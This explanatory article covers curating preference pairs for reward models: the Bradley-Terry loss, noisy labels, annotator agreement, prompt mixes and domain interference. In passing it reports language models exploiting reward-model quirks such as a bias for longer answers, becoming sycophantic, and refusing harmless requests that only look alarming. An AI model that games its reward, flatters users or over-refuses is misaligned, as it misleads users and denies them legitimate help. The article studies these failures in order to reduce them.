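# Curating preference data for reward models: choosing prompts, balancing chosen and rejected responses, and handling ties and doubtful labels

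## How a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as the response's score. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful or honest answer, so the reward model must learn from examples. The standard example is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, people and AI systems can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

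Curation covers the choice of prompts and everything else developers do to the pairs before training. It matters because of how training uses each pair.

### From a prompt to a score

Anthropic released an early set of preference pairs in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how they were collected. A crowd worker typed a request and saw two responses, from either one language model or two. The worker picked the more helpful and honest response, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

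*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reprints one of these pairs, in which a person asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The first response asks what kind of running interests them. The second agrees to help and asks what kind of program they want. The worker chose the first response.

Workers also recorded how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest available strength and gave all the others equal weight. Each remaining training example contains three texts (the conversation so far, the chosen response, and the rejected response), with no record of how close the choice was. Workers on the harmlessness task were instead told to pick the more harmful response as they tried to provoke the model, so the response they picked should get the lower score.

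To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). This sped up collection because a ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training batch.

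The reward model itself starts out as a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took one that they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations, removed the final layer, which produces next-word probabilities, and trained the rest to output one number. They then ran reinforcement learning with an algorithm known as PPO (proximal policy optimization). For each response, the language model receives the score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

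reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model, π the language model in training, π₀ the same model before reinforcement learning, and β the weight of the penalty.

The penalty is necessary because the reward model's scores become unreliable on responses unlike those in the pairs. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model against one of the two. The two reward models gave similar average scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that part of the gain came from quirks in its half of the data. A small flaw in the pairs can therefore have large effects, since reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards whatever responses the flaw favours.

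### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Most reward models use the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item i has a positive strength pᵢ, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Lambert gives the full derivation from there: write each strength as the exponential of a score, divide through by the numerator, and the probability becomes

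P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The difference in brackets is called the margin. A margin of zero gives a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the margin grows.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. They assume that every response has a fixed true value, and that an annotator sees each value through a personal bias and picks whichever response then looks better. They also assume that the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. Real annotators surely don't fit these assumptions exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning,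 treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which seems a reasonable way to view it.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair that means making this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The margin is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to the annotator's choice, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other response, the margin would be −0.8, the probability 31% and the loss 1.17.

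Training then adjusts the network's weights using the gradient of the loss, which is

( σ(margin) − 1 ) × gradient of ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Each step moves the weights in the direction that widens the margin. The size of the step contains the factor 1 − σ(margin), which is the probability that the model gives to the choice the annotator did not make. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's pairs and averaged their margins for each pair. Putting three of their published averages into the formulas shows how much this factor varies:

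| Request | Average margin | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | 1 − σ(margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | −5.86 | 0.3% | 5.86 | 0.997 |
| An outdoor running routine | 0.0027 | 50.1% | 0.69 | 0.499 |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

In the pair about the address, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one offers an address. The models separate the two so clearly that the pair has almost no further effect on training. The pair about studying has a factor more than nine thousand times as large, and Wang and colleagues class its label as incorrect. This makes noisy data awkward to train on, because the loss corrects the model most strongly when it disagrees with the label, whether the model or the label is wrong.

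The factor is only part of the step size. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) grouped pairs with nearly the same margin and found that the gradient still grew with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. Two programs that differ by a single bug have similar representations, so the pair produces a weak update even when the model ranks it wrongly. On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs for testing reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. Reweighting each pair to offset the distance raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs in all four of the researchers' set-ups, by 3 to 8 percentage points, and raised the average over all categories by 1.2 to 1.7 points.

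### Only differences within a prompt count

Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no margin, so the loss stays the same. The amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state formally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift all scores so that their labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

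A score of 3 for a poem and a score of 1 for a piece of code therefore do not show that the poem is better. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code gives no basis for comparing poems with code. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt by convention, but the formula works equally well for responses to different prompts, and Sun and colleagues argue that annotators should compare across prompts too.

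The label "chosen" is also relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is only better than the one it was paired with, and that both may be wrong. Features that the two responses share contribute little or nothing to the margin. If both responses to every medical question in a dataset are cautious, the reward model can't learn from those pairs whether caution is good.

### Any difference can lower the loss

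The loss depends only on the scores, so it falls whenever chosen responses score higher, whatever the reason. If the chosen response is the longer one in 70% of pairs, and a reward model measures only which response is longer, its loss is lowest when it scores the longer response higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The average loss then drops from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.61, and the model ranks 70% of the pairs correctly. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted their own labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might not notice anything odd.

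Length in this example is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but does not make a response better. A reward model usually learns both quality and length. How much weight it gives length depends on how well length predicts the labels after the model has accounted for quality, and on how easy length is to detect, which is very easy.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reviews earlier findings that reward models often favour longer answers even when these are no more helpful, and that models trained with human feedback remain sycophantic (they flatter users or agree with them too readily). *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looks for such shortcuts during training by changing a response's surface features but not its meaning, then measuring how much the margin changes. Obvious pairs seem to make reward models rely more on these shortcuts. When Wang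 and colleagues trained a reward model only on the 10% of pairs with the largest margins, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the loss on other pairs rose. They concluded that the model had learned surface patterns.

Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a separate set of comparisons, and the models were 86% accurate overall. Their worst failure was on a question about how US presidential elections work. The better response admitted to not knowing, but the reward models gave a much higher score to a fluent explanation with several errors, including a claim that there are 270 electors (there are 538). Bai and colleagues suspect that the human-written text was too unlike the model-written responses in their training pairs. The labels may also have contributed, because nobody expected the crowd workers to check facts, and they often preferred responses with broken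 web links.

### One label does not show how strong a preference is

Suppose that 60 out of 100 annotators would prefer response A to response B. A dataset with a single label for this pair most likely records a win for A, and the record looks the same as it would if all 100 agreed. The loss on that one label keeps falling as the margin grows, so nothing in the label itself stops the margin from growing towards infinity, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. With all 100 labels the average loss would be

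−0.6 · log σ(margin) − 0.4 · log σ(−margin)

This is smallest where σ(margin) = 0.6, at a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The 40 dissenting labels hold the margin down.

Preference datasets rarely have that many labels for a pair. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models with the Bradley-Terry model. It had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so the averaging has to happen across similar pairs. A neural network tends to give similar responses similar scores. If 100 pairs resemble one another and 60 of the labels favour the same kind of response, the margins settle somewhere near 0.41. Developers also usually train for only one pass over the data, which gives the network less chance to memorise individual labels.

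There is reasonable evidence that score differences predict preferences well on familiar data. Bai and colleagues sorted held-out pairs by the difference in score and checked how often the crowd worker had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, these frequencies closely followed the logistic curve. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

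However, this method wastes data because it ignores how strong each preference is. In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues added response times as a measure of strength, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and matched the standard Bradley-Terry loss with 61 to 83% of the data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) similarly criticizes most methods for either ignoring graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better", or adding them to the loss through rules of thumb. The standard Bradley-Terry loss also doesn't allow for ties, although statisticians have extended the model to include them as a third outcome.

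Another limit of averaging, which matters more for curation, is that it removes only errors that point in different directions. If annotators share a bias across all similar pairs, such as favoring confident answers, the reward model learns that bias as if it were quality.

### Who labels, and how often they agree

The early datasets came from small groups. At first, about 20 crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's data. Bai and colleagues selected workers by how well they wrote, expecting good writers to also be good judges. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them a screening test.

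Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on about 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. They checked only about 320 examples, and Bai and colleagues suspected that these were a poor sample because their reward model was also several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points, and a separate group that had taken no screening test reached 77.3%. Anthropic measured agreement between researchers and workers, while OpenAI measured agreement among workers, so the gap between their figures is weak evidence about whose labels were better.

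If every pair had a right answer and every labeller missed it equally often and independently, 72.6% agreement would imply that about 16% of labels were wrong. Disagreement is probably concentrated in close pairs, where calling a label "wrong" is too strong. Reward models also fit the preferences of the particular people who label the data. When Ouyang and colleagues tested theirs on labellers whose choices were not in the training data, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6%.

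These numbers are now out of date. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the human data for the most popular models, and developers buy it from specialised vendors in weekly batches. A small contract costs around $500,000, and buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Language models now do some of the labelling. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, was an early example that used AI feedback instead of human labels for harmlessness. In *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Chalkidis surveyed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found a growing reliance on model-generated data. The documents contain little on how companies select and train annotators, choose prompts or filter pairs, so much of what outsiders know about curation comes from academic experiments and open datasets.

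### What curation can change

Some of those experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the score r(x, y) with β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), so each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model.

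Before either kind of training, a developer has to choose the prompts, balance the chosen and rejected responses, and deal with ties and doubtful labels. The mix of prompts determines where the scores are meaningful, because margins exist only between responses to the same prompt, and recovering the strength of a preference requires averaging over enough similar pairs. Balancing the responses keeps length, format or position on the annotator's screen from predicting the label. The standard loss treats ties and doubtful labels as certain, and gives them the most weight when the model ranks the pair the other way.

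## Choosing the mix of prompts

The Bradley-Terry loss constrains a reward model's scores only on the prompts in the dataset. On other kinds of prompts, the scores depend on how the model generalizes from the dataset and on the language model it was initialized from.

A reward model's skill on one kind of prompt sometimes carries over poorly to another. In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading reward models on tasks where the response must stick to a supplied text: answering questions from web pages, describing a restaurant from a structured record, and summarising news articles. They scored 88.8 to 94.4% on RewardBench but only 72.9 to 78.1% on these tasks, where the model with the lowest RewardBench score did best.

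In other cases a surprising amount carries over. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs each from different online forums, treating the answer with more net votes as the chosen response. A copy trained only on the mathematics board of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena users 62.9% of the time and scored 83.3% on RewardBench. A copy trained on all of Stack Exchange did almost the same (62.8% and 84.4%), but one trained on Reddit, which covers a much wider range of subjects than the mathematics board, reached only 55.1% and 77.0%. A wide range of topics therefore doesn't guarantee useful pairs. What makes one response better than the other also matters, and this differs between kinds of prompt.

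### Four kinds of prompt

Open-ended prompts have many good answers, which differ in taste, tone and completeness. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives the example of two definitions of "armed robbery", one terse and highly formal, the other long and casual. Neither is better until the prompt makes clear what the person needs. The formal response should be the chosen one if the prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and the casual one if it asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

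Zhou and Li built 1,097 sets of four responses, wrote prompts to suit each response, and tested 24 reward models. The best model ranked about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and picked the right response out of four 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A reward model can learn to match responses to what a person wants if the training prompts state it. When they don't, the label mostly reflects the annotator's own taste.

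Closed-ended prompts, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", have one right answer. Suppose the chosen response says "Canberra" in one sentence, and the rejected response is a well-organised paragraph about Sydney. From pairs like this, the reward model can learn that correctness matters more than polish. Pairs teach this less well if the wrong response is also worse written, since the model can then rank them correctly without knowing the answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, avoids this in its chat pairs by inserting an error into a good response from a single strong model, sometimes changing just one word.

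Reasoning prompts also tend to have a right answer, but a response has to reach it through several steps. For example, a prompt might ask how a price compares with the original after a shop raises it by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. The chosen response multiplies 1.2 by 0.8 and concludes that the price is 4% lower. The rejected response wrongly says that the two changes cancel out, but it is shorter and reads well, so the reward model has to evaluate the derivation to rank the pair. Two responses can also reach the same answer even though one contains a faulty step.

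Code belongs here too, although correctness doesn't always decide the label for a coding prompt. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discusses two C++ programs with functionally identical logic. The preferred program includes a working example, while the other has its main function commented out. A reward model learns about presentation from this pair but nothing about bugs.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues saw the effect on a larger scale. They told annotators of coding pairs to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these pairs scored 54.8%, barely better than guessing, on the coding part of JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is correct and the other is not. A model trained only on the project's science and mathematics pairs scored 66.7%.

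Safety prompts need some pairs in which the chosen response refuses and others in which it helps. When someone asks how to read a partner's private messages in secret, the chosen response declines and the rejected one gives instructions. When someone asks how to kill a frozen process on a Linux computer, the chosen response gives the command and the rejected one refuses because the word "kill" looks alarming. If a dataset contains only the first kind of pair, the reward model can lower its loss by giving every refusal a high score.

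Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *WILDREWARD* that a small number of examples can shift the balance. They trained reward models without preference pairs, on 186,000 responses from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. A language model graded each user's satisfaction from their next message, and the reward models learned to predict the grade. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, so a further check looked for such complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset.

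| WildReward, 4 billion parameters | Refusing is right | Answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the search for implicit praise | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

The figures are accuracies on the safety part of RM-Bench. Without the refusal check, the model prefers an answer to a refusal almost regardless of the request. In the third row, dropping the search for implicit praise lowered accuracy by 22 points on prompts where refusing is right, even though that search only added about 12,300 positive examples and had nothing to do with refusals. Dropping both steps also lowered accuracy on those prompts less than dropping the refusal check alone. The model's preference between refusing and answering seems to shift easily, and a repeat of the experiment could well give quite different figures.

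### Removing one dataset at a time

The simplest way to see what one part of a mix contributes is to leave it out and train again. Jiao and colleagues did this with their "branch-and-rethink" reward model, which writes an analysis before it chooses a response. The model first picks up to three criteria that matter for the request, such as factual accuracy or safety, and lists possible problems. It then rereads both responses with those problems in mind.

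Their mix contained four datasets. Besides RM-Bench, they tested the models on RMB, a benchmark of 49 real-world scenarios that covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows the change in percentage points from removing a dataset, for models with 14 and 8 billion parameters.

| Dataset removed | Approximate pairs | RMB, 14B | RMB, 8B | RM-Bench, 14B | RM-Bench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
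| Skywork (safety, instruction-following, reasoning) | 80,000 | −5.0 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| HelpSteer3 (general requests, code, several languages) | 40,000 | −4.4 | −3.8 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Math-Step-DPO (step-by-step mathematics) | 10,000 | −2.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 8,000 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Jiao and colleagues attribute the 5-point drop to the loss of their only source of safety data. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show it, because the Skywork dataset made up more than half of all the pairs and also contained instruction-following and reasoning data. Removing HelpSteer3, which excludes unsafe prompts, caused nearly as large a drop. A cleaner test would remove only the safety pairs from Skywork.

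The mathematics result is easier to interpret because that dataset is small and covers one subject. Removing it lowered the larger model's score by 2.1 points on a benchmark that mostly tests other things. The effect of removing the code dataset is small and could be noise, since Jiao and colleagues report only one figure for each version. They suggest that the larger datasets already cover some of the same skills.

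Removing one of the four datasets never lowered either model's RewardBench score by more than 0.8 points. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have concluded that none of the datasets mattered much.

### Adding a missing domain

Zhang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment. They trained one reward model on 50,000 pairs drawn at random from a public mix of chat, safety and reasoning data, and a second on the same pairs plus 33,000 from the three tasks that need a supplied text. The added pairs raised accuracy on those tasks from 74.0% to 86.0%. A model trained on the 33,000 pairs alone had reached 85.9%, so including the general data did not reduce accuracy on those tasks.

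Adding the new pairs didn't harm performance on the old domains either. The RewardBench average rose from 85.4 to 86.1%, mostly because reasoning improved from 90.5 to 92.4%. However, the second model had 66% more training data, and no pairs were removed from the existing domains. The result therefore doesn't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should replace some chat pairs with summaries. OpenAI's o3 labelled both the training pairs and the test pairs, so part of the 12-point gain may come from learning o3's particular preferences. Its labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 81% of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues checked.

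Adding data can also make a reward model worse. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on different parts of their dataset, starting each time from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| General, science and code | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual only | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| All of the above | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| General only | 77.1% | 69.7% |
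| Science only | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code only | 73.5% | 72.0% |

The model trained on everything did worse on both benchmarks than either of the first two. Response length seems to be a large part of the reason. The English model (the first row) preferred the correct response 84.6% of the time when both responses were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. The multilingual model fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The preference for longer responses is apparently stronger in one group of labels than in the other, and a single score has to compromise between them. This difference may come from the annotators more than from language, since a different company supplied them for the multilingual pairs.

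It isn't obvious which of the first two models is better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used each to train a language model with reinforcement learning. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests with a language model as the judge, the score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one, even though the multilingual model scored higher on RM-Bench. But the two runs also used different prompts, and automatic judges may share the English model's bias toward longer answers.

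Training on the full mix worked better for reward models that write a critique before scoring. One such model trained on all the data scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench. Versions trained on only the English or only the multilingual pairs scored higher on RM-Bench (82.8% and 84.2%) but lower on JudgeBench (73.4% and 72.3%).

### How domains interfere with one another

All domains share the network's weights, so a training step for one domain changes the loss on the others. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, write this down for a small step. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on domain d, λ_d the weight of that domain in the mix, and η the step size. The loss on domain e then changes by approximately

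−η · ( λ_e · ‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d · ⟨g_e, g_d⟩ ), where the sum runs over all domains d other than e

The first term is the improvement on domain e from training on its own pairs. Each inner product ⟨g_e, g_d⟩ is positive if training on the two domains changes the weights in similar directions and negative if it changes them in opposing ones. When the negative terms outweigh the rest, training on the mix makes the model worse at domain e.

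Su and colleagues observed both signs. They trained a critique-writing reward model on mathematics pairs, then on mathematics and code, then on mathematics, code and safety, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Mathematics | 96.4% | 91.6% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics and code | 94.0% | 93.4% | 68.0% |
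| Mathematics, code and safety | 92.6% | 93.8% | 82.2% |

Training on mathematics pairs improved the model's judgement of code by almost 5 points before it was trained on any code pairs. But it also lowered the model's accuracy on safety, and each domain added later lowered its accuracy on mathematics.

To reduce this interference, Su and colleagues trained a specialist for each domain and then trained one general model to imitate all three. Critiques of mathematical answers are long, so mathematics supplied 63% of the text that the general model learned from, against 22% for code and 15% for safety. To correct this imbalance, which is not visible in the number of prompts, they multiplied each domain's loss by its target share of the text divided by its actual share. With equal targets, the multipliers would be about 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety.

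Without this reweighting, accuracy was 3.4 points lower on code and 2.5 points lower on safety, but essentially the same on mathematics (0.1 points higher). Evidently, the weight on mathematics could be cut substantially without reducing accuracy there.

The adjustment changes how much each word counts during imitation, not the number of prompts, so the figures don't translate directly into shares of a dataset. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't have this exact problem, because each pair contributes one term to the loss regardless of the responses' length. But a domain full of obvious pairs still influences training less than its share of the dataset suggests, because those pairs barely change the weights.

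### Which kinds of prompt benefit from more data

To study scale, Wang, Lin and colleagues trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs they collected from Stack Exchange. During training they tracked the loss on 12 test sets of three types.

In the first type, one response has a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or an answer to a different question. The loss on these sets fell steadily with more data, whatever the size of the model. The second type is objective, with answers that can be checked, and the results depended on model size. The model with 1.5 billion parameters improved on none of the six objective sets. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved on all six. The third type is subjective, with labels from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4. The loss on these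 sets soon levelled off or even rose, including for the largest model.

Wang, Lin and colleagues think that style explains much of this. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of pairs in which the chosen response was longer, but on only 57% of pairs in which it was shorter. With more data, accuracy on the shorter-chosen pairs kept rising, while accuracy on the others stayed about the same. The model was learning to rely less on length, which would lower its agreement with judges who like long answers. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the subjective labels from people. More training data still brought no improvement, and they leave the reason open.

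Training on the forum data first still helped when models were then trained on smaller, more careful datasets. Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on about 7,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2, with and without the forum training first. The forum training raised accuracy on OffsetBias, a set of well-written but flawed responses, from 78.9% to 86.6%. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena preferences rose less, from 63.3% to 64.9%.

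Later work supports the finding that scale does little for subjective preferences:

- *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests reward models on pairs of creative texts that don't differ in objective quality. Standard reward models were right 52.7% of the time, and versions with 27 billion parameters did worse than versions with 7 billion. Models that reasoned in writing before judging reached 81.8%.
- *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compares seven reward models whose scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, ranged from 59.0 to 84.1%. On everyday subjective tasks they all scored between 60.0 and 68.7%. The explanation it offers is that people themselves split roughly 70 to 30 on such tasks.
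- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures how well reward models predict the preferences of individual users. In the InternLM2 family, the model with 7 billion parameters beat the one with 20 billion in all three subject areas.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about scale than the WorldPM experiment, because the finished models they compare differ in training data as well as in size. The gap in *Beyond Correctness* also suggests that the type of reward model may matter more than the amount of data.

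The explanation based on style has less support. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes an attempt to use WorldPM as the reward model in reinforcement learning. Longer responses scored higher, and the language model's answers soon grew longer and longer. This should not have happened if WorldPM had stopped relying on length. However, a small remaining bias has a far larger effect in reinforcement learning than on a fixed set of test pairs.

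For open-ended prompts, it may be better to spend money on choosing annotators and on prompts that state what the person wants than on collecting more data. There is some evidence that the number of people matters. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size, one from ten times as many users as the other. The model trained on data from more users did better at every size they tried. More users probably also bring more varied prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variety of tastes or the variety of topics helped.

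Even where more data helps, the benefit per pair shrinks quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much a language model can gain from training against a reward model. They prove, for a simplified setting, that the gain is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ measures how much response quality varies, K limits how far the language model may move from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The idea behind the formula is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so each new response adds less than the one before.

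Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results. Under this pattern, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 12%, if K is not the limit. Because p appears next to M in the formula, comparisons irrelevant to a prompt don't help with it. Both points suggest covering a missing domain before enlarging one that already has plenty of pairs. This is an extrapolation, since the theory doesn't model separate domains, but it fits the large gain that Zhang and colleagues got from a domain their first model had never seen.

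### A real mix: HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference is a dataset of 40,476 human-labelled pairs from the chip company NVIDIA, and its makers document the choice of prompts unusually well.

| Part | Pairs | Share | Source of prompts | Stratified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | WildChat | Topic and complexity |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) | 4,918 | 12.2% | WildChat | Topic and complexity |
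| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | ShareGPT | Programming language |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | ShareGPT | Natural language |

ShareGPT is a collection of about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered up to April 2023. WildChat has a million conversations and runs to April 2024. In stratified sampling, developers divide the prompts into groups (strata) and sample from each one to control its share of the dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the languages roughly in proportion to their presence in ShareGPT. Python is the largest of the 14 programming language categories in the code part, at 38%, and Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part, which covers 13 languages.

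The mix also determined who could label the pairs. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the STEM part, work experience in software engineering for the code part, and fluency in the language for the multilingual part. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. A developer who raises the share of a specialised domain has to find and pay more annotators with that expertise.

Older prompts may also be easier. In the multilingual part, annotators' preferences clustered around "no difference", whereas in the other parts most annotators clearly preferred one response. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that people asked simpler questions in early 2023 because chatbots were weaker then, so the responses differed less in quality. Another possible reason is that the two annotation companies trained their workers differently. The code prompts came from the same old collection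 but still produced clear preferences, which at least slightly favours the second explanation.

The dataset's makers removed potentially unsafe prompts with automated and manual checks. This protects annotators and makes the dataset easier to release, but users who need unsafe prompts have to get them elsewhere, as Jiao and colleagues did with Skywork. The English reward model still scored 90.4% on the safety part of RM-Bench, and the multilingual one 94.1%, although neither had trained on unsafe prompts. This is probably because the Llama model they started from had already been through safety training. The prompts a mix needs therefore depend partly on what the starting model can already do.

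### Putting a mix together

The first step is to classify the available prompts by topic, language and difficulty. A language model can do this cheaply if someone checks a sample by hand. It also helps to record which of the four kinds each prompt belongs to and what will decide its preference label. If annotators judge responses to a coding prompt by their comments and style, that prompt should not count as training data for finding bugs.

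Popular requests appear many times in chat logs, so leaving in duplicates would give them a larger share of the mix than intended. Zhou and Li first removed exact copies. They then converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped prompts with very similar numbers, and kept one from each group.

This is also the time to separate training prompts from test prompts, because a reward model that has already seen a test prompt will look better than it is. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes a set of 4,000 prompts drawn from five sources, with a fixed quota for each. The team left out a sixth source because it overlapped with a common benchmark of factual accuracy. After removing duplicates, they divided the prompts into 3,000 for training, 400 for validation and 600 for testing before generating any responses.

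The developer then has to set each category's share of the prompts, with little guidance beyond the intended use. If half of the requests to a future assistant will be about code, code should have a substantial share. Rare requests with serious consequences, such as dangerous ones, need more than their natural share. The safety prompts should include enough harmless ones that look alarming to keep the reward model from favouring refusals.

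None of the experiments above shows what share of the prompts should come from each domain. Most of them add or remove a whole dataset, which changes the annotators, the models that wrote the responses and often the amount of data along with the prompts. None varies one domain's share in small steps for a standard reward model while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The best shares probably depend on the starting model and on how reliable the labels are in each domain.

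The closest evidence comes from DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, found that 100,000 prompts sampled almost uniformly made a strong baseline. The developers then tested removing one domain at a time, and combining 50,000 examples from the baseline mix with 50,000 from a single domain. The domain of the prompts did not reliably predict which skills improved, because the contrast between the two responses mattered too. More data did not always help, so the developers also tuned the size of the dataset.

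*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), also about DPO, describes a mix selected from five public datasets by quality, difficulty, task type and reward score. It was 30% smaller than one of the five and gave better results across 14 benchmarks, but the best composition varied by task. A near-uniform mix, adjusted towards the intended use, therefore seems a sensible first attempt, which developers should expect to change.

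After setting each domain's share, the developer samples prompts within it. If most of the available mathematics prompts are simple arithmetic, they could fill a 20% share for mathematics, so the developer needs to divide the share further by topic and difficulty. Some combinations of topic and difficulty will have too few prompts. The developer can then write new ones or accept a smaller number, since repeating the same prompts adds little variety. Later filtering can remove more pairs from one domain than from another, so the developer needs to recount the shares before training.

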